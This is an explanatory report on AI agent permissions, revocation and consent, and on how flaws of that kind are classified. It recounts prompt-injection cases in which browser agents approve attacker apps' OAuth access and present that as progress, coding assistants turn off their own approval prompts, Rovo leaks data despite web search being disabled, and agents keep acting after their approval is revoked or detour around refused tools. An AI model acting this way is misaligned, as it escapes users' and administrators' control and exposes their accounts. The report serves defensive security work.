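Under the paper's definition, a revocation is complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. An administrator who sees only the stages up to C3 can't tell whether the revocation worked, because those stages look the same whether or not the gateways have updated.

To demonstrate this, the researchers set up eight gateways on separate machines, with two receivers that each passed revocations to four of them. They then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender saw a success. But the disconnected gateways kept the old permission, and of the 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 still took effect. After the researchers restored the link, no calls did.

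The researchers assigned 112 calls to the four gateways they cut off, and every one got through. Because they chose that number, it isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails. The test shows that a system can report a successful revocation while half of its gateways don't enforce it.

Another test used an AI agent that chose its own next steps. When revocation worked normally, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. With the fault, the agent made 344 calls, which led to 145 changes to files and databases. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the agent could carry on with its task in the faulty runs and so made far more calls.

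### Checking authority at the moment of effect

Finding every queued job and every copied permission may be impossible. Instead, a service can check, just before making a change, whether that change is still authorised. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorisation.

A collection of 17 security advisories covers flaws that the vendors have since fixed. Thirteen concerned the agent OpenClaw, two the code editor Cursor and two Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the user gave approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, a product didn't display the full command that a user approved, or it let an action approved on one machine run on another. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one, someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. In another, the product carried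 out a queued action although the owner had since tightened the policy.

These numbers don't measure how common such flaws are, because Santos-Grueiro looked for cases that fitted set criteria and left out other kinds, such as forged approvals. But the 12 cases do show that faster revocation wouldn't be enough. The products had applied valid approvals to the wrong actions, so there was nothing to revoke.

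His rule is that at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact effect at the moment it happens. Leaving out some subscripts, he writes it as:

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C. Valid(x, J)

Here x combines the current state of the system with c, the exact effect about to happen. C is the set of justifications offered for it, and J is any one of them. The formula means that the effect is authorised if at least one justification is valid, and a justification is valid only if it passes every one of these tests:

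Valid(x, J) ≡ Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

- **Shape:** J contains each kind of evidence that the service's policy requires.
- **Trusted:** Each piece of evidence comes from someone entitled to provide it.
- **Coherent:** All the pieces belong to the same justification.
- **Live:** The approval, g, is still in force and covers exactly this effect.
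- **Current:** The facts the approval relied on, P, are still true.
- **Ready:** Any earlier steps that had to finish, O, have finished.
- **Bound:** The link b between the approval and the request shows that this is the request the approval describes.
- **Eligible:** Nobody has cancelled the part of the work, e, that the request comes from.

Santos-Grueiro's main example is an agent that is about to deploy a new version of a program. The agent reads the only approval and prepares the deployment. The owner then revokes that approval, but the agent doesn't know this and sends its request. The service checks the program file, the destination and the settings, and finds that none has changed. An ordinary service would then deploy the new version and report success.

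Under the rule, the service also checks the approval. Live(g, c) is now false, so the only justification is invalid and the service refuses the deployment. If a colleague had separately approved the same deployment and that approval were still valid, the service could go ahead.

The test for coherence is less obvious. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8, and a second manager approves the change to that version but later withdraws the approval. A service that checked each fact separately would find one approval that is still in force (the first manager's) and one that refers to the current version (the second manager's). It might then make the change, even though no approval for version 8 is still in force. Santos-Grueiro constructed this case and found no example of it among the advisories.

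The service also has to check the approval and make the change in a single step, so that nobody can revoke the approval in between. One test of this used three small systems, each with four authorised and four unauthorised requests. A last-minute check of the resource, separate from the change, let through 9 of the 12 unauthorised requests. Making the full check as part of the change blocked all 12 and still allowed all 12 authorised requests.

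### How models behaved when approval disappeared

Such checks might matter less if the agent itself noticed that it no longer had permission and stopped. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved making lasting changes. He told each model that it could make a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. After the model had started work, he withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

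In some runs the model received no signal, in others a notice, and in others a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authorisation when the service didn't check.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
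| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's safety filters refused some of its requests.

The figures for runs without a signal are high partly because of the test design. In 22 of the 36 cases, no check would have revealed the change, so finishing the task always counted as unauthorised. In the other 14, checking again would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma in 13.

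Notices worked well for the stronger models. Qwen did worse partly because it often prepared and made the change in one go, before the notice could reach it. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status in 34 of 36 runs and rarely went wrong, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12 and Qwen never did. An assistant should therefore tell the model promptly when a user disconnects an app, instead of relying on the model to check.

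Santos-Grueiro also gave the models two realistic programming tasks. Each model had to fix an old bug in Requests, a widely used software library, then test and publish the result. In some runs, he waited until the model had read the approval, then silently revoked permission to publish to production, the live version.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did four runs in which the service checked only that the files were consistent. All 12 changes went through even though their approval had been revoked. In another 12 runs, the service also checked the approval, and no revoked changes went through. With this check, the service still allowed all 12 publications in runs where the approval remained valid. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

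The contrast between 12 and none is expected, because a service that never checks the approval can't refuse on that ground. The models' behaviour is more informative. Their code passed the tests in every run, but none of them checked the status before first trying to publish. Someone judging the agents by their work alone would have counted 12 successes. Standard benchmarks can have the same flaw. In a test based on customer service tasks, the official scorer gave full marks for changes that the models made after losing permission.

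Refusals didn't always stop the work. In 11 of the 12 runs where the service blocked publication to production, the agent published to a separate test site it still had permission to use. The instructions had named this option in advance, so agents without that guidance might do worse.

### What the method takes for granted

Santos-Grueiro gives computer-checked proofs that his method lets no change go through without a valid justification, as long as certain assumptions hold. The method doesn't require trust in the agent, its prompts or anything it reads, but it does require trust in the service that makes the change, the program that selects the justification, the software that gathers the evidence, and everyone who issues approvals or reports facts. The policy must also list every fact that matters, and the agent must have no other way to make the change. For example, if a company's policy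 doesn't list contract expiry, the check won't catch an expired contract.

The method is also weaker when different companies hold the approvals and the data, as when a user approves an action in ChatGPT and Google carries it out. Google can't check OpenAI's approval records and change a calendar in one step. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. But if the user withdraws approval after that, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes legitimate actions more likely to fail because they arrive too late.

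His program took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler check of the same evidence, in a process of about 50 milliseconds. The bigger obstacle would be persuading services to adopt it, since each one has to decide which facts an approval depends on and build the check into the way it makes changes.

Even then, the check would cover only changes, not information that has already leaked. It also would not stop a payment if planted text had led the assistant to request it and the user had approved that exact payment by mistake.

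## How connections and permissions get switched on without the user

An assistant can have access that the user never chose to give, or that they thought they had turned off. This can happen in at least four ways, and each skips a different human decision.

| What happens | Example | Human decision skipped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent grants new access | A browser agent approves an outside app's request to use the account | The account holder's own click on the consent screen |
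| The assistant changes its own settings | A coding assistant turns off its approval prompts | The user's choice to change the setting |
| A capability stays reachable after someone switches it off | An administrator turns off web search, but the assistant can still open web pages | None. The administrator decided, but the product carried out only part of the decision |
| The vendor or app developer changes the terms | An app that could only read files gains a tool that deletes them | A fresh decision about the new terms |

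Some of these cases need an attacker. Others need only a product update, or a setting that does less than its name suggests.

### When the agent clicks "Approve"

A consent screen protects an account only if the account holder personally presses the button to approve access. Criminals already get around this protection through consent phishing, in which they register their own app and lure people to the provider's genuine consent screen to approve it. A browser agent, which reads web pages, clicks and fills in forms, often works in a browser where the user is already signed in, so it can also press the button.

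*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to switch on a connection or permission without the user. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. An attacker's two-sentence note on the page linked to another site, where an outside app was requesting access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any outstanding setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note in the guide supplied a webhook, which is a web address where a service automatically sends notifications, in this case about the account's billing events.

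The agents used an open-source framework with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 runs (53 access approvals and 20 webhook registrations). When harmless text replaced the attacker's notes, no agent approved or registered anything in 92 runs. Most of those pages also lacked a link to the request, which weakens the comparison, but 20 of the webhook runs kept the link to the settings page.

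The notes presented the action as a routine step in the work, without telling the agent to ignore the user. The consent screen displayed a permission with the word "privileged" in its name, and the agents approved it even on a version of the page with an instruction to review the request first. In the example Hossen prints, the agent then reported the approval to the user as progress.

An approval like this can do more lasting harm than a renamed meeting, because the attacker's app has its own grant and can keep using the account after the agent has finished. Disconnecting the assistant wouldn't revoke that grant, so the user would have to find and remove the attacker's app separately.

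The webhook case is less clear-cut, since the user asked for setup work. Hossen counts the registration as unauthorised because the user never chose where the billing events would go. This fits the rule that content may fill in details of a task but not add a recipient.

Hossen also tried instructing Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task, not page text, could authorise an approval. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the instruction. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The agent also failed to complete one of ten approvals the user requested.

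On an earlier version of the pages, the same instruction had cut the attack's success rate to 1 in 10. Those pages marked the attacker's note as untrusted in their underlying code, which no attacker would do. But they also used standard consent-screen wording, as real services do, so the instruction might work better in practice than the 7-in-10 result suggests. The experiment can't show which difference mattered.

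### Checking the request against the user's task

Hossen's remedy is a check at the service, where the approval would take effect. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of exactly what the user's task authorises, which he calls the authority envelope. For an access request, each entry names the app, the account and the scope. For a webhook, it gives the address. The rule can be written as:

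Accept(r) ⇔ details(r) ∈ E

The service accepts a request only if it is in the task's envelope. If the user asks only for a summary, the envelope is empty and the service refuses every request. If the user asks the agent to approve a named app's access to a named account, the envelope contains only that approval. The service fixes the envelope before the agent reads any page, so text on a page can't add to it.

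The check did not make the agents harder to fool. They sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs, and some tried again after a refusal, for a total of 103 requests. The service refused all of them, but it accepted the action in all 73 control runs in which the user had named it in the task.

In another test, the user asked the agent to approve an app's access to one account, but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the service refused each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and did not try to approve it in any of its 8 runs. An envelope that named only the app would have allowed Claude Haiku 4.5's incorrect approvals.

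Some risk remained even after the service refused a request. In 49 of the 53 access runs with the check, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step for the user. Someone who trusted the assistant might then approve it themselves, and the service would have no grounds for blocking the approval. Hossen recommends that the service notify users of the refusal directly.

The 70 refusals were bound to happen, since the attack tasks had empty envelopes and the test server offered no other route to the action. The harder problem is producing a correct envelope. Hossen's program recognised only two forms of authorised task and treated every other request as authorising nothing. A program that had to interpret everyday requests would sometimes block approvals the user wanted or allow ones they didn't. Hossen's program also took the scope from the server's record. A real app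 chooses which scopes to request, so a real envelope would have to specify them.

The test server was also simpler than a real service. It had no login step, password prompt or second confirmation, and it recorded approvals without issuing a token. Google would need a way to recognise that an agent was using the account and to receive the envelope from the user's side. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange this more easily, because it controls both the agents and the applications.

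The 73-out-of-73 result is also not a general success rate. On the earlier pages, GPT-5.4 approved the request in 4 of 10 runs, and in none when the note was less direct and in small print. The agents in the main test had no security instructions. Hossen did not test Anthropic's own browser extension, which is supposed to get the user's explicit permission before it grants an authorisation.

### Assistants that change their own settings

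An assistant that can edit files may be able to edit the file that controls when it must ask for approval. Johann Rehberger described several flaws of this kind in a series of reports on AI tools published in August 2025.

Amp, a coding assistant made by Sourcegraph, had a settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking and the MCP servers it could use. According to *Amp Code*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Amp could change this file without the developer's approval. Text planted in source code could therefore lead Amp to approve its own commands or connect to an attacker's tools. Rehberger reported the flaw in July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days.

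Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes a similar problem. Copilot could edit a project's settings without asking, including one that turned off all its confirmations. It could then run commands on the developer's computer. Rehberger reported this on 29 June 2025 and credits two other researchers who also found it. Microsoft was already tracking the issue and fixed it in August.

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, in MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted there that it knew of no exploitation, but it did so the day after the entry appeared, so the note is little evidence of whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

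Amazon's coding tool Kiro was a third case. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) confirms that injected instructions could act through Kiro's settings files without human confirmation, even in Supervised mode. Since 1 August 2025, Kiro has required confirmation for these actions in Supervised mode. AWS doesn't mention the same protection for Autopilot, the other mode it lists as affected.

After finding the flaw in Kiro, Rehberger suggested moving sensitive settings from the project folder to the user's profile, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. That helps if the assistant can write only inside the project. It wouldn't have been enough for Amp, which already kept its settings in the user's profile and could write there.

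In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) listed the same kind of weakness in Cursor, Roo Code, Zed and Claude Code. Some of the attacks required the user to have let the agent edit files automatically. Developers commonly allow this for convenience, probably without thinking of the settings file.

Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, describes this as privilege escalation, because permission to edit files becomes permission to do much more. Asking the user to approve each command doesn't prevent it if the assistant can first turn off the approval prompts. The host has to treat changes to its own settings differently from other edits, or keep those settings where the model can't write. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate similarly keeps its policy where the model's output can't change it.

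A tool server can also start without anyone tricking the model. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a case where a developer opened a project folder while Amazon Q was active, and Amazon Q started the tool servers defined in that folder. It gave no visible sign of this and didn't let the developer decide whether to trust the servers.

All of these cases involve coding assistants, which work with files on the developer's own computer. ChatGPT and Claude store the record of a user's connected apps in an online account, so an attacker would usually need some other way to change it, such as a tool that controls the assistant's settings.

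### A switch that leaves another route open

Sometimes a person makes the right decision but the product doesn't fully carry it out. Rovo is an AI assistant from Atlassian, which makes Jira for tracking work and Confluence for shared documents. An administrator can turn off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation, perhaps to stop company data from reaching outside websites.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo could send data to an attacker even with web search turned off, because that setting left in place a separate tool for opening web pages. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sent the contents of tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's website without asking for approval. When the user returned to the chat, they saw only the suggested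 changes to their tickets.

An administrator who turns off web search could reasonably think that Rovo will stop contacting websites that nobody in the company chose, though Atlassian could argue that the setting covers only searching. To rely on the setting, administrators would need to know which tools it removes.

PromptArmor says it reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked it and opened a case but sent nothing further for more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. This account comes only from PromptArmor, which sells services for monitoring the risks of AI products.

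The same kind of gap can matter without an attacker. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that when a host refuses one tool, agents often use another to get the forbidden result if an error message suggests a way to continue.

A restriction may also apply only to new connections. A company with ChatGPT Enterprise can stop employees from connecting supported work accounts to a personal ChatGPT workspace, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't automatically disconnect accounts already connected. An administrator who turns on the restriction after an incident may therefore leave the connection that caused it in place.

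### Google's change to Gemini

A vendor can change what an existing setting does. In June 2025, Google told Android users by email that, from 7 July, Gemini would be able to help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and their phone's utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". That setting let Google keep users' chats and use them to improve its products.

Many people thought this meant Google was overriding their choices. Slashdot's *Unless Users Take Action, Android Will Let Gemini Access Third-Party Apps* quotes an Ars Technica report that Gemini would be able to interact with third-party apps even if users had previously blocked it. But the email, reproduced in Malwarebytes' *No thanks* (2025), also told people who had already turned these features off that "they will remain off", which Malwarebytes called a contradiction.

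Google's explanation, reported in Android Authority's *Google clears the air about that Gemini email* (2025), mostly resolves the confusion about the email. Gemini had two kinds of switch, one for activity and one for each connected app. Before the change, turning off activity also stopped Gemini from using the connected apps. After the change, it no longer did so for the apps covered by the email.

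| What the user had turned off | Before 7 July 2025 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Apps Activity only | Gemini could not use the apps | Gemini could use them if their own switches were on |
| The switch for an app | Gemini could not use that app | Gemini still could not use it |

Google called the update "good for users", and it did help some of them. They could now set a timer by voice without letting Google keep their chats and perhaps use them for training. But people who had turned off activity to keep Gemini away from their messages lost that protection unless they found the other switch. Google told them about the change and let them opt out, but didn't ask them to agree first.

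Google says that turning off the setting now called Keep Activity still leaves Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities available on Android, although it makes connected apps unavailable on the web and on iPhones. Users can turn off each of these four apps separately.

### Apps that change after the user connects them

App developers often change the terms too. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them (37%). PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has an interest in making them look alarming. The last column below follows from how OAuth works and is not part of PromptArmor's data.

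| Change | PromptArmor's count | Would the user have to consent again? |
|---|---|---|
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 | Yes, before an existing grant could cover them |
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 | Only if the tools need a scope the user hasn't approved |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for making changes | 21 | Only if the tools need a scope the user hasn't approved |
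| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 | No |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions for the model | 283 | No |

Under OAuth, an app that wants scopes beyond those the user approved has to ask again. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* gives an example. The updates added actions that could change a user's data. OpenAI warned that some connections might need reconnecting, and told administrators to review the scopes and authorise them again where necessary.

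A new tool that fits within an old scope is harder to notice. Suppose a calendar app offers only a tool for reading events, but it originally requested a scope that also allows editing. If the developer later adds a tool for deleting events, the existing token allows it. The user consented to that scope months earlier, probably thinking the app only read their calendar.

PromptArmor says users are rarely notified or asked for consent again, but doesn't report how often either happens. Few read-only connectors gained tools for making changes, less than 1% of the total. But some well-known apps' connectors changed a lot. Dropbox's went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could make changes rose from 3 to 10.

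A model uses a tool's description to decide when to call it, so rewriting the description can also change when the tool is used. Some connectors also give the model separate instructions. PromptArmor gives the example of Aleph, which instructed models to submit feedback whenever one of its tools gave a poor result. No consent screen would show the user an instruction like that. It was presumably meant to help the developer fix problems, but the feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

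Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring fresh approval, or narrower permissions, whenever an app adds a tool or changes what its tools accept. Doing this for every edit would bring back the frequent prompts that people stop reading. It seems worth interrupting the user for a new tool that deletes files or sends messages, but not for a spelling correction.

### Could planted text turn a disabled app back on?

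As of early December 2026, no known public report or security advisory describes a case in which injected text read by an assistant turned an app such as Gmail back on after the user had disabled or disconnected it. No known bug-bounty rule mentions this case either.

The closest rules come from OpenAI, which in March 2026 began paying for reports of attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the programme covers connectors, and DIGIT reports that it also covers flaws in MCP connections that let someone act under another person's account. An attack that turned Gmail back on and then leaked an email would probably qualify if it worked at least half the time, though a less reliable attack could still do damage if the attacker can keep trying.

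An app can also seem to turn itself on for ordinary reasons. According to Anthropic, Claude selects by default which of a user's connected apps to load in a conversation. In ChatGPT Business, many apps are on from the start, but OpenAI controls access to an app separately from authorisation of the user's account, so seeing an app in the list does not by itself mean that the assistant can read anything in it.

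An attack that turns an app back on without the user may be possible, even though none has been reported. Researchers have had little need to look for one, because so many users leave their apps connected. How hard the attack would be depends mainly on what remains after the user turns the app off.

| What the user did | What remains | What it takes to restore access |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the app | The link, the grant and a working token | A change to a setting in the assistant |
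| Disconnected it without revoking the grant | The grant, and possibly a token | A new connection, perhaps without a full consent screen |
| Revoked the grant | No lasting permission | A new connection and fresh consent at the service |

If the user only disables Gmail, the assistant's maker still has a token that Google accepts. The host can restore access just by putting Gmail's tools back on the list it gives the model. Anthropic describes a switch in Claude that turns on an already connected service for a conversation. Google doesn't take part in this step, so it can't ask the user to confirm. A software bug, or a tool that let the model change settings, could have the same effect as the user clicking the switch.

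If the user revokes the grant, changing the setting has no effect, because Google rejects the old refresh token. The assistant has to send the user through Google's sign-in and consent screens again. Some companies build revocation into their own controls. Mistral's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?* explains that disconnecting Gmail from its assistant, Le Chat, revokes the authorisation, so later requests fail. At WisdomAI, a smaller company, reconnecting an app revokes the old token, then makes the user sign in again.

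Anthropic tells users that disconnecting an app "removes Claude's access immediately", but this doesn't cover what the other service keeps on record if the user hasn't also revoked the permissions there. The OAuth standard allows a service to establish the user's approval without asking again. If the service still has the old approval on record, the user might therefore reconnect without seeing the full list of permissions.

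Google's own apps work differently in Gemini because Google runs both the assistant and the apps. A user can connect one just by turning on a switch. According to Google's help page, if a user selects an unconnected app while typing a prompt, Gemini either connects it or asks for permission. Google therefore has to keep the user's selection separate from anything Gemini reads, though no public evidence shows that text in an email could connect an app.

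Turning an app back on might also revive old approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes how agents save a user's approval and use it to decide later actions. One of them, Goose, saves the approval under the tool's identity. If a host kept such a record while an app was off, a user's earlier choice of "always allow" might still apply when the app was turned back on.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back permissions. Ding and colleagues describe agents that resume from a saved checkpoint, for example after a crash. The agent may word its requests slightly differently the second time, so outside services treat them as new. It can then reuse a permission it had already used up and repeat an irreversible action.

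Checking permission just before each sensitive action, as Santos-Grueiro proposes, would help here too. In scripted tests on local systems, described in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a system that did this refused all 112 actions based on outdated permission, while one that relied on an earlier check refused none. This check would catch a call to Gmail while the host's records still showed it as disabled. It wouldn't help if an attacker had first got the assistant to change those records, so the model must not be able to change the setting.

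Revoking the grant avoids that problem, because Google then decides whether to restore access. This protects the user less if the assistant also controls a browser where the user is signed in to Google. The assistant may then need only one click to grant consent again, and the agents in Hossen's tests were willing to click. Requiring a password or fingerprint that the agent can't supply should prevent this, but Hossen did not test it.

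## How these vulnerabilities are classified and scored

If a researcher found that planted text could make an assistant use a disabled app, the assistant's maker would have to classify the flaw. That classification affects which team fixes it, whether the researcher gets paid and whether the flaw appears in public databases.

Suppose a user has disabled a mail app but hasn't revoked the grant. The host no longer lists the app's tools for the model, but would still run a call to one of them. The user asks for a summary of a shared document. Text planted in the document leads the model to search the mailbox and email the results to an outsider. The host runs both calls, and the mail service accepts them because the token is valid.

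Several public schemes could apply. Nobody has filed such a case, so the last column is a reading of each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Where this case would go |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risks, ranked | Prompt injection (first) and excessive agency (third) |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks of AI agents | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) and tool misuse (ASI02) |
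| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' goals and techniques | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), then use of the agent's tools (AML.T0053 and AML.T0086) |
| CWE | Weaknesses in products | Missing authorization (CWE-862) |
| CVE | Single flaws in named products | A number of its own, if someone assigns one |
| CVSS | Severity of a single flaw | A score from 0 to 10 |

### Risks and attack techniques

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose ranked lists of security risks help developers decide what to work on first. Its 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

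Prompt injection is in OWASP's top ten because of practitioners' opinions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom used the technique, and we can't tell from incident records which explanation is correct.

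Excessive agency, up from sixth place, has firmer support. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says it is the risk on which expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly. Zenity has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection for AI agents, but the risk is also easier to observe because it concerns what an agent did.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a model's bad output cause damage, whatever the reason for that output. The causes are too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. For example, an assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail may use an extension that can also send mail. The developer could choose an extension that only reads mail, request a read-only scope, or require the user to press "send". OWASP also gives an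 example similar to the disabled app, in which a developer tries out an extension and drops it, but the agent can still call it.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). It gives EchoLeak as an example of agent goal hijack (ASI01), and puts memory poisoning under ASI06 and explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions under ASI09. The disabled-app case might also count as identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), which Microsoft summarises as exploiting delegated trust or inherited credentials. This overlap does little harm in a list for setting priorities, but an engineer can't tell from the category which part of a product to change.

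*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes attacks in terms of the attacker's goals ("tactics"), such as gaining access or stealing data, and the ways to reach them ("techniques"). *LLM Prompt Injection* is technique AML.T0051, and its indirect form, AML.T0051.001, covers the planted document. The mailbox search would be AML.T0053, in which an attacker uses tools available to the agent. The outgoing email would be AML.T0086, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, in which an attacker sends data out through a tool that can write.

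These labels are useful for comparing incidents and deciding what to look for in logs, but they don't identify a fault in the product. The attacker would still have used AML.T0051.001 even if the host had refused both calls.

### The flaw that someone can fix

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the mistakes that make products vulnerable. The obvious entry for the planted document is *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish users' input from developers' instructions. MITRE lists "prompt injection" there only as an "attack-oriented term", and warns that indirect injection may need a different entry if the root cause is trusting a third-party source.

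Other entries describe the missing control more directly:

- **CWE-862, missing authorization.** The product makes no authorisation check when someone tries to use a resource or perform an action. This fits a host that never looks at the user's setting before it runs a call.
- **CWE-863, incorrect authorization.** The product makes a check but gets it wrong, for example by consulting an old copy of the setting.
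- **CWE-441, the confused deputy.** The product passes on a request without preserving who it came from, so the request appears to be the product's own.
- **CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges.** The product acts with more permission than the task needs. This fits a mail summariser that can also send.

In April 2026 MITRE published *CWE-1448*, a selection of 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products. It includes CWE-862 and CWE-250 (also called "Excessive Agency"), but not CWE-863 or the confused deputy. In it, MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

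For the disabled app, the flaw was the missing check, and prompt injection was one way to trigger it. If the document were harmless and the model called the mail app by mistake, the host would still run the call, and the assistant would still search a mailbox that the user had closed to it. Nassi and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call indirect prompt injection an "attack vector", separate from its possible outcomes.

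If the assistant's maker classifies the case as prompt injection, it will probably go to the people who train the model or run the filters. They can reduce the attack's success rate and will use that rate to measure their progress. If the maker classifies it as missing authorisation, it goes to the engineers who build the host. They can make the host check the setting before every call, and test the fix by confirming that the host refuses every call to a disabled app. The mail service can do little in either case, because it received a valid token and could not see the setting.

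Some injections can't be redescribed so neatly. EchoLeak, for example, would have passed a check on each separate action, because the flaw lay in how Copilot combined those actions and displayed the answer.

### Who gets a CVE number

A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and large software companies usually do so for their own products. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak and CVE-2026-24301 to CoSnitch. But SafeBreach lists no CVE for the flaw that let phone notifications steer Gemini, according to The Hacker News, although Google treated the report as a high priority.

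Google fixed the Gemini flaw on its own servers, so users had no update to install, and CVE numbers exist largely to help people track updates. The missing number therefore doesn't mean that the flaw was less serious. Microsoft also fixed CoSnitch on its own servers, but it published a CVE number anyway. Comparing the two companies' assistants by counting CVEs is therefore partly a measure of how much each company publishes.

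The weakness labels in CVE records vary too. Microsoft described CoSnitch as "command injection", and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) shows that Microsoft labelled it CWE-77, the general entry for command injection. A more specific entry beneath CWE-77, CWE-1427, had existed since 2024. GitLab used CWE-1427 for a flaw that let an attacker extract a private issue through prompt injection, according to GCVE's *CWE-1427*. In November 2026, a record for Amazon's Kiro carried both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, which covers operating system commands, according to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A search for CWE-1427 would find the GitLab and Kiro flaws but miss CoSnitch.

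"Command injection" is also an awkward description of CoSnitch. It suggests that Microsoft should have neutralised special characters in the input, but the attacker's request could be ordinary language. The fault was that a link could submit a request as though the user had typed it. An older entry, CWE-352, arguably fits better because it covers web applications that don't verify whether a user meant to send a request.

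### How a severity score is calculated

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. A short code called a vector records each judgement as an abbreviation. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) gives the CVSS 3.1 vector for CoSnitch.

The attack works over the network (AV:N), isn't complex (AC:L) and needs no privileges (PR:N). A user has to click a link (UI:R). The effects stay within the vulnerable component's area of authority (S:U, for "scope unchanged", which is unrelated to OAuth scopes). The possible harm is high for confidentiality (C:H), integrity (I:H) and availability (A:H).

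CVSS gives each judgement a fixed weight. The first part of the calculation measures how easy the flaw is to exploit:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The other part measures the harm. "High" has a weight of 0.56, so:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

The sum is about 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. If the attack had needed no action from the user, instead of one click, the weight for interaction would rise from 0.62 to 0.85 and exploitability to about 3.89. The sum would then be 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, and CoSnitch's rating would move from high to critical.

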